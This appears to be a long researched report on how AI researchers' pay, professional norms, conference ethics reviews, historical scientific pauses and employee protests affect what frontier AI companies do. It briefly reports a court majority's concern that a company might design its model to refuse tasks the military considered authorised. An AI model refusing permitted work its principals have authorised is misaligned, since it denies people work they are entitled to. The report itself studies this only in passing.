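Changing a scientist's topic is much more expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for research on a narrow subject. Scientists could choose whether to enter. Myers estimated how much funding it takes to make a scientist change topic by comparing the money available with how far the subject was from each scientist's earlier work. A shift of one standard deviation, which for a virologist might mean testing a vaccine for a different virus, required a fourfold increase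 in expected grant funding.

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers (2019) put the cost of changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent at roughly $4 million, more than any of the agency's common grants. Scientists who won the competitions moved towards the topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

Some of scientists' reluctance to change topic is practical and doesn't come from objection. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000 and that specialised knowledge is hard to replace, so a scientist might be happy to change topic and still find it too expensive or difficult. AI researchers can probably switch more easily, because the same models and computers serve many purposes. A company can also hire new graduates who haven't specialised yet instead of persuading reluctant experts to switch. Such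 hiring may explain how whole industries follow the market, as the studies of medicine and energy found, even though individual scientists barely change direction.

### Pay and retention at frontier companies

Meta's recruiting in 2025 shows how much it can cost to hire AI researchers. In June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and Lucas Beyer, one of several researchers who left OpenAI for Meta around that time, denied having received such a bonus. According to the New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted when the company roughly doubled its offer.

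Some people turned down even larger offers, but a refusal may last only a few months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, had rejected a package from Meta that might have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta that October, and two more of the startup's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

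Several rich companies wanted the same few people, which would have pushed up pay even if nobody had moral objections. These sums therefore don't show how much extra companies paid to overcome such objections. Measuring that premium would require comparing offers to the same person from companies with different reputations, as Stern did with biologists, but press reports rarely include the competing offer.

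Retention figures have a similar problem, because employees may stay for money as well as for their values. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire put two-year retention at 80 per cent for Anthropic, 78 per cent for Google DeepMind, 67 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Meta. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that colleagues who turned Meta down thought the best they could do there was make money, while at Anthropic they could affect humanity's future. They may well have thought so, but Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, so shares worth $10 million in March were worth almost $30 million six months later, before allowing for dilution.

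DeepMind retained almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, even though it is owned by a large advertising company. This is a reason not to attribute too much of Anthropic's retention to its mission.

Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because it would be unfair to colleagues doing similar work. A company that pays similar people alike can't win back one researcher without raising everyone's pay. Meta negotiated one person at a time, so it could offer $250 million to one recruit without paying it to thousands of others. If a company in the example could pay each of its 200 recruits only the premium that person needed, its extra cost would fall from 40 salaries to 20.

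Shares also give staff a reason not to slow their own company down. An engineer might hold $5 million in shares that will double in value if the company keeps up its pace, but grow by only 40 per cent if it pauses for safety work. Arguing successfully for the pause would cost that engineer $3 million. An engineer who leaves before the shares vest (become theirs to keep) may lose even more. These sums are realistic for some staff, since the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

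Wealth can have the opposite effect once employees are able to sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares. Someone with enough money to retire can afford to resign or turn down the next offer, and a higher salary will do little to change their mind. Staff at companies that pay in shares may therefore be most compliant just before a sale and more independent afterwards.

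### What happens when AI does more of the research?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. If a company can do the same work with half the staff, objections cost it much less. In the example, it would need 100 people instead of 200, so the premium would fall from 20 to 10 per cent and the extra pay from 40 salaries to 10. The company that needed 800 people would pay a premium of 40 per cent instead of 80.

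A company that needs to hire most of the available researchers has to employ some who disapprove of what it does. If it needed only a tenth of them, it could also be choosier about attitudes and do without those people. Managers would then give less weight to a petition such as *Pacing the Frontier*, because they would have less to fear if the signatories left.

OpenAI's figure covers tasks that people chose to hand over, probably because they thought an agent could do them, so it doesn't mean that companies need 46 per cent fewer researchers. Many research problems take weeks, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth attempting. A company might also keep all its staff and run more experiments, as one would expect if agents help each researcher produce more.

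Automation could even make some objectors more powerful. Suppose the company now needs only 100 people, but the remaining work is so difficult that only 250 of the original 1,000 can do it. If their premiums are still spread evenly, the company has to pay a premium of 40 per cent, twice what it paid before automation. Each resignation would also remove 1 per cent of its human researchers instead of 0.5 per cent.

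Which researchers lose influence first depends on which tasks AI agents do well. OpenAI reported a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. On these figures, the people who monitor training runs are among the easiest to replace, and they are well placed to notice when a new model is doing something it shouldn't.

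## Do professional codes and norms change what scientists and engineers do?

If an engineer refuses a task, the company can usually find another engineer to do it. A professional norm could make the second engineer refuse too, but the political philosopher Rob Reich thinks AI has few norms that strong. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared the field to "a late-stage teenager" that has just noticed its own powers. He said computer science graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s, so the field has had much less time than medicine or law to build ethical institutions.

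Reich's evidence is that almost nobody can name an AI scientist whose colleagues ostracized them over a model. He thought that someone who built a system to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities. A 2020 case partly contradicts this. After researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced such a system, more than 1,000 people signed a protest letter, and Springer Nature said it would not publish their paper. The protesters could influence a publisher but could not stop anyone from building or selling the system.

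### What gives a norm force

Older professions can punish people who break their rules, and they teach the rules before anyone starts work. AI has weaker versions of most of these mechanisms:

- A doctor who loses a licence can't legally practise. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model.
- Journals and conferences can refuse a paper. AI researchers can post it online instead, and companies often prefer not to publish at all.
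- A public agency can withhold grants. Frontier companies get their money from investors and customers.
- Colleagues can expel or shun an offender. A computing society can expel a member too, but employers don't require membership.
- Medical students learn a common set of rules. People come to AI from many subjects, and Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, found that familiarity with ethical principles varied among 414 people in AI jobs in 43 countries.

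Biomedical researchers also need a review board's approval before they experiment on people. Reich points out that an AI researcher who collects photographs from the web to look for criminal tendencies typically doesn't need anyone's approval.

### A code without enforcement

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affects decisions. They gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. About half the participants read that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. The others read that it followed the ACM code, and saw a short version of it.

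The code made no statistically significant difference to how people answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose one option, compared with 50 per cent of those without it, and even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both groups had just read about ethical standards, so the experiment tested the wording of the code, not whether a reminder about ethics helps. In other occupations, several studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and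 others found no effect.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than the professional code. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result fits Reich's observation that professions often reform only after a scandal, such as the Nazi medical experiments.

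### Recognising a problem and being able to fix it

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) asked software engineers about ethical concerns they'd faced at work and what they did about them. The study drew on 115 survey responses and interviews with 21 of the respondents. Because people volunteered, it can't show how common such concerns are, but it describes in detail what happens when someone raises one.

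One engineer got opposite responses to two concerns he raised. When he reported an error in a simulation of crane safety, the company investigated at once, because several cranes had recently been in well-publicised accidents. In another job, he objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and proposed that the software mark borderline cases for checking. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

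The engineers found it easiest to fix bugs and hardest to challenge a company's whole business. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, since the only real remedy was for the company to close. Some succeeded by giving a reason other than their ethical concern. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance argued that software that identifies faces was too hard a project for such a small team, and persuaded managers to switch to software that checks whether two photographs show the same person.

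Personal circumstances also limited what people could do. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse, while immigrants on employer-sponsored visas could have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. One respondent's company let everyone opt out of military projects. That kind of policy makes refusing less risky, which a code of principles doesn't do.

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 80 per cent agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked the developers what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used for surveillance. Seventy-four per cent said they would build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the matter. The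 sample wasn't random, and people may behave differently in a real job. But if the figures are roughly right, a company could easily staff the project with developers willing to comply. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest industry-wide codes like those in medicine and law, with protection for workers who follow them.

### Ethics at AI conferences

Conferences have more power than professional codes because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers gave authors little guidance, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

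*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and discussed benefits more than harms. About 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The share was 25 per cent for theory papers and 1 per cent for papers on social aspects of machine learning. Birhane and colleagues had found that only 1 per cent of highly cited earlier papers discussed possible harm, so the requirement probably changed what authors wrote.

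NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely for a poor broader impact statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), only 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

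The organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors can now answer "No" when the checklist asks whether they discussed both positive and negative impacts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No", explaining that it mentions a benefit but no harms. That may be reasonable for a paper on statistical methods. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy and doesn't reach a paper's readers.

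The best evidence on whether conference reviews change research comes from ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes reviews even of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version.

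| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17 per cent of the papers had changes to the research itself, such as removing people's identifying details or obtaining consent. The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once ICLR had rejected the paper. New reviewers at the next conference might never learn of the problem.

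The 17 per cent may understate the effect of the flags, because the study can't detect projects that authors abandoned. If flags had led authors to abandon another 100 papers, the share would be 176 out of 546, or 32 per cent. The study also doesn't compare flags with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often. But most flags probably didn't redirect the research, since reviewers usually see a paper after its authors have collected the data and run the experiments.

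Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review at an early stage, and want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Stanford has tried something similar with grants. Stanford HAI describes a pilot scheme that requires applicants for certain funds to undergo an ethics review by a panel from several disciplines. The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, and 58 per cent of the researchers surveyed afterwards said the review had influenced the design of their project. The researchers were judging their own work, so this isn't directly comparable with the ICLR result, but they could still change their plans easily and hadn't yet received the money.

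### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists persuaded their whole field to postpone some experiments. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

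As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The request was narrow, and the letter promised an international meeting to decide what to do next. Several of the signatories led the field, and Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of them depended on public grants. The technique also offered very little profit yet. Genentech, the first major company to use it, was founded in 1976.

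The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

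*Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025) credits Asilomar with leading to a safety framework approved by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, so scientists who broke them risked losing their funding. Compliance was voluntary for companies. Congress considered legislation but didn't pass it.

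Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, uses Martin Cline as an example of what could happen to a scientist who broke research rules. In 1980 Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted gene therapy on patients without approval. He lost positions and grants, and his career never recovered.

### Who was missing at Asilomar

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. Later critics have argued that this made a political question look technical. Biologists could work out how to contain bacteria, but they had no special authority to decide whether society should engineer living things or who should own the results.

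The organisers had a practical defence: agreement on containment was hard enough to reach in a few days, and a wider debate might have left them with no rules at all. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a say and eventually allowed the research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. After several months the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

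The objection applies to AI too, because even an effective norm could impose preferences that most people don't share if it were written only by developers. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the public. In the UCL survey, researchers preferred to consult the public about how people use AI rather than about what to build.

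### Genome editing before and after He Jiankui

Forty years later, biologists faced a similar problem with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to descendants. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the tool, became alarmed when other scientists reported the birth of monkeys from edited embryos, according to Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026). In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

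In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had edited a gene linked to HIV infection. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired that year's summit. He told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", as he and Robin Lovell-Badge recall in the collection edited by Jamieson and colleagues.

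The failure was partly that He's work wasn't detected in time. Greely names seven academics who had talked with He about editing human embryos. All said they had discouraged him, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the announcement, but none of them told anyone in advance. One, Matthew Porteus of Stanford, said he had considered telling someone but didn't know where to go. Scientists also have good reasons to keep confidences, because colleagues share less when they fear exposure or theft of their ideas. Greely is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report dangerous or unethical research, but admits it would be difficult to decide what they should report and to whom.

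He Jiankui's university fired him, funders withdrew their money, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Reich regards the scientific community's rejection of him as the sort of norm that AI lacks. However, Greely notes that such work was already illegal in the US, the UK and most of Europe, and apparently in China. It is hard to tell how much scientists have held back since then because they fear their colleagues' rejection rather than prison. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no later attempts when they wrote, but they were reluctant to credit the summit statements for this.

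The summits also had a version of Asilomar's problem. After He's announcement, the 2018 organisers called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Greely objected that they no longer required agreement in society, and thought scientists' leaders should have said plainly that the final decision belonged to the public. The 2023 organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable, and said public debate was important for deciding whether anyone should use it.

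So far, scientists have given up little money by respecting this norm. Many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which limits the demand for editing. That could change, because in 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans for research on editing embryos, and their investors may eventually want a product.

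### The boycott of missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. They believed that a reliable shield was not feasible and that trying to build one would worsen the arms race. About 6,500 academic scientists signed, including more than half the professors in the top 20 American physics departments.

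Many of those who signed the boycott pledge gave up fairly little, since they had other grants or worked on subjects the programme didn't need. Those who didn't sign faced no formal penalty, and universities sent in thousands of proposals for the money. Most of the programme's budget went to defence contractors and government laboratories, so a boycott by professors could not have stopped it.

The US spent roughly $30 billion on the programme over the next decade and never deployed the shield Reagan had described. The technical problems and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain why. The physicists may have had more influence by criticising the programme as experts than by refusing to work on it. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, whose members had access to classified information, concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser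 and particle-beam weapons could work. Members of Congress who wanted to cut the budget could cite that assessment whether or not physicists refused to work on the programme.

### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing | Missile defence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | A few specialised laboratories | Many genetics and fertility laboratories | Universities, contractors and government laboratories | A few companies, plus many developers who adapt published models |
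| Main source of money | Public grants | Public and private | The military | Private investors and customers |
| Would outsiders notice a violation? | Probably, on publication | Perhaps only after a birth | Usually, since most contracts were public | Often not, if the work stays inside a company |
| Commercial stakes | Very small | Small so far | Large for contractors | Very large |
| Did law or official rules follow? | Yes, as grant conditions | Yes, and many bans came first | No rule supported the refusal | Partly, and differently in each country |

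The main similarity with 1974 is that there are few frontier companies. Their leaders could meet in one room, as the biologists did. But companies now build nearly all the leading models with private money, so no public funder has the power over them that the NIH had over biologists. Berg argued in 2008 that scientists should work out rules with the public while most of them are still in publicly funded institutions, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

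Biologists could also define a violation more clearly, because a doctor either transfers an edited embryo to a womb or doesn't. AI models improve gradually, and a general model has both harmless and dangerous uses, so honest researchers could disagree about whether a training run had broken a norm. A norm against a particular use, such as autonomous weapons, which many AI researchers already oppose, would be easier to define. The missile-defence boycott suggests that even with such a norm, the customer may find other people to do the work.

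A request modelled on the 1974 letter from Berg and his colleagues would name a few AI experiments, state the conditions for resuming them, and come from people who wanted to run them. *Pacing the Frontier* had the right kind of signatories, since they worked at the companies whose research they wanted to be able to slow. But they asked only for the ability to slow down later, while the 1974 signatories promised to stop at once.

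## What have AI company employees achieved by protesting or resigning?

Employees can press their company to stop a project by signing letters, resigning or talking to journalists, without having to change the norms of their whole profession. Since 2018, people at AI companies have done this mainly over military uses of AI and the safety of the most capable models.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones and help find targets. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking the company to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for warfare (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, and around a dozen employees resigned.

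Within two months, Google partly met both demands. In June it announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI weapons, or surveillance tools that break international norms. However, Google didn't cancel the contract early, and the principles let it keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

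The Pentagon found other suppliers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. The software company Palantir later became Maven's main contractor, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its contract to almost $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed the project or made it more expensive, but there is no reliable estimate of either effect.

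Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google executives pointed to global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The company had already been moving back towards military customers. In 2022 it won a share, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, of a Pentagon cloud-computing programme worth up to $9 billion.

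Nothing outside Google required it to keep the pledge. If managers wanted to drop it, employees could only protest again, and the staff of a large company changes a lot in seven years.

### Where employees' leverage comes from

Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attributed the success of the 2018 campaigns partly to bargaining power. This depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and how much it suffers itself.

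AI employees were in a strong position in 2020 because companies found them hard to replace, as their salaries showed. They were also fairly united, since many had attended the same small conferences and held similar views. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Their employers also mostly sold to the public, and Belfield thought Google was more sensitive to consumers' opinions than Palantir, which depends on a few large clients.

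Other conditions favoured the companies. Few employees belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly even after they left. Belfield also expected universities to train many more AI specialists, who might be easier to replace and have fewer values in common.

Employees' success also depends on how much their demand would cost the company, a factor missing from Belfield's list. Suppose 50 engineers would resign over a contract, and each would cost $1 million to replace. The company would lose money by keeping a contract that earns $15 million in profit, but it would gain by keeping one that earns $250 million. Google's initial share of Maven was reportedly about $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year.

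Some of the clearest successes involved specific demands that the organisation could meet without giving up too much. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. If it had never planned to, it gave up almost nothing by saying so. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors went on strike for a day over sexual harassment. The strike contributed to Google's decision to stop forcing full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitration.

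Employee protests can fail even when a company would lose little money by giving in. In 2018, Microsoft employees wrote an open letter against the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft kept the contract, although its value of $19.4 million was tiny for the company.

Belfield also describes AI employees as potential veto players, people whose agreement a change requires. In 2018, managers and officials seem to have assumed that only they had to agree, but it turned out that employees had to agree too. Employees can stop their own employer from selling a service to the Pentagon, but they can't stop the Pentagon from using that service if it can buy it from another company.

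### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the refusal came from Anthropic's leaders. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused two days later. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

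The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US government had previously used only for foreign companies. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. President Trump also banned them across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If so, the company lost many times what the contract was worth.

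Anthropic said that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The first reason depends on values, but someone with no moral objection to autonomous weapons could agree with the second. Employees' opinions may also have affected the decision. Anthropic recruits people partly by presenting itself as the responsible choice, and it might have lost some of them if it had given in.

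Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report that the judge issued a permanent injunction against three measures: the designation under one of the laws, the government-wide ban, and the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

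In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

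The September ruling is discouraging for anyone who hopes that developers' values will limit what governments do with AI. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. On this reasoning, the government can treat a supplier's principles as a reason to buy from another company.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

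During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to keep their own companies from agreeing to what Anthropic had refused. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked their leaders to keep refusing the same two uses. The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

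The plan could only work if every capable company refused, and it failed almost immediately, as a competitive determinist would have predicted. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Musk's xAI also agreed to "all lawful use".

However, OpenAI's decision led some customers to boycott ChatGPT, employees to object, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, to resign. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of it, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine this guarantee.

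More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, also filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that blacklisting an American company would damage the country's AI industry. Their employers could tolerate the brief more easily than a demand to give up a contract.

Google signed its AI contract with the Pentagon in late April 2026. Close to 600 employees had signed an open letter opposing the deal by the time news of it leaked, and the number later rose to about 1,000. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. The contract states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this doesn't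 bind the Pentagon. Bullock interprets the contract as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

About 3.5 per cent of Google's employees signed the 2018 letter (about 3,000 of roughly 85,000), compared with 0.5 per cent for the 2026 letter (about 1,000 of roughly 190,000). Fewer employees may have objected, but organising them had also become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the deal.

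Giving in to employees would also have cost Google much more in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it could turn down a small contract and expect to keep its other government business. By 2026 it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose Google thought a refusal had a one in five chance of leading to a similar designation, which would cost it $5 billion. The expected cost of refusing would be $1 billion. If replacing each engineer cost $1 million, as assumed earlier, refusing would be cheaper only if more than 1,000 engineers would otherwise resign.

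The evidence that scarce skills give employees leverage is mixed. Companies compete harder for the best AI researchers than they did in 2018, and pay them far more. But Laura Nolan thought layoffs had weakened technology workers in general, and that companies now expected AI to replace some engineers. Researchers who left Google over the contract would also find that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic was the main exception, so Google risked losing some researchers to a direct competitor.

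Public pressure may explain why OpenAI conceded more than Google did. Employees of both companies made the same demand within a few months, but only OpenAI faced widespread customer boycotts. This fits Belfield's point about companies that sell to consumers. Google sells to consumers too, but it signed after several rivals had, and the news attracted less attention.

### The right to warn

Safety campaigns have often asked instead for the freedom to tell outsiders about problems. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Within days OpenAI said it would not take such shares from anyone and released most former staff from the promise.

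On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

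They argued that companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems, and that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts while many of these risks are legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
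- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier company adopted all four commitments in response. The fourth was the hardest to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the company's own process had failed. The following month, Anthropic said it would not enforce past agreements to stay silent against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. The signatories also helped draw lawmakers' attention to whistleblowers, and California later gave them some protection.

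It is hard to credit the letter with OpenAI's biggest concession, because the company abandoned its threat to take people's shares after press coverage and Kokotajlo's refusal, before the letter appeared. The demand to drop that threat was specific and easy to meet, and OpenAI had almost no public defence for its old policy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports over 115 million views for the resignation post,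 which may include many people who saw it more than once.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This made his warning more credible, because researchers at other companies had mostly resigned after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but criticised that company too.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and the company could easily manage without him, so his influence had to come from publicity. His warning described a general danger and included no evidence that Anthropic had broken a rule. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

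*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hirschman worried that exit removes an organisation's best critics, but in this case the resignation also prompted a colleague who stayed to speak publicly.

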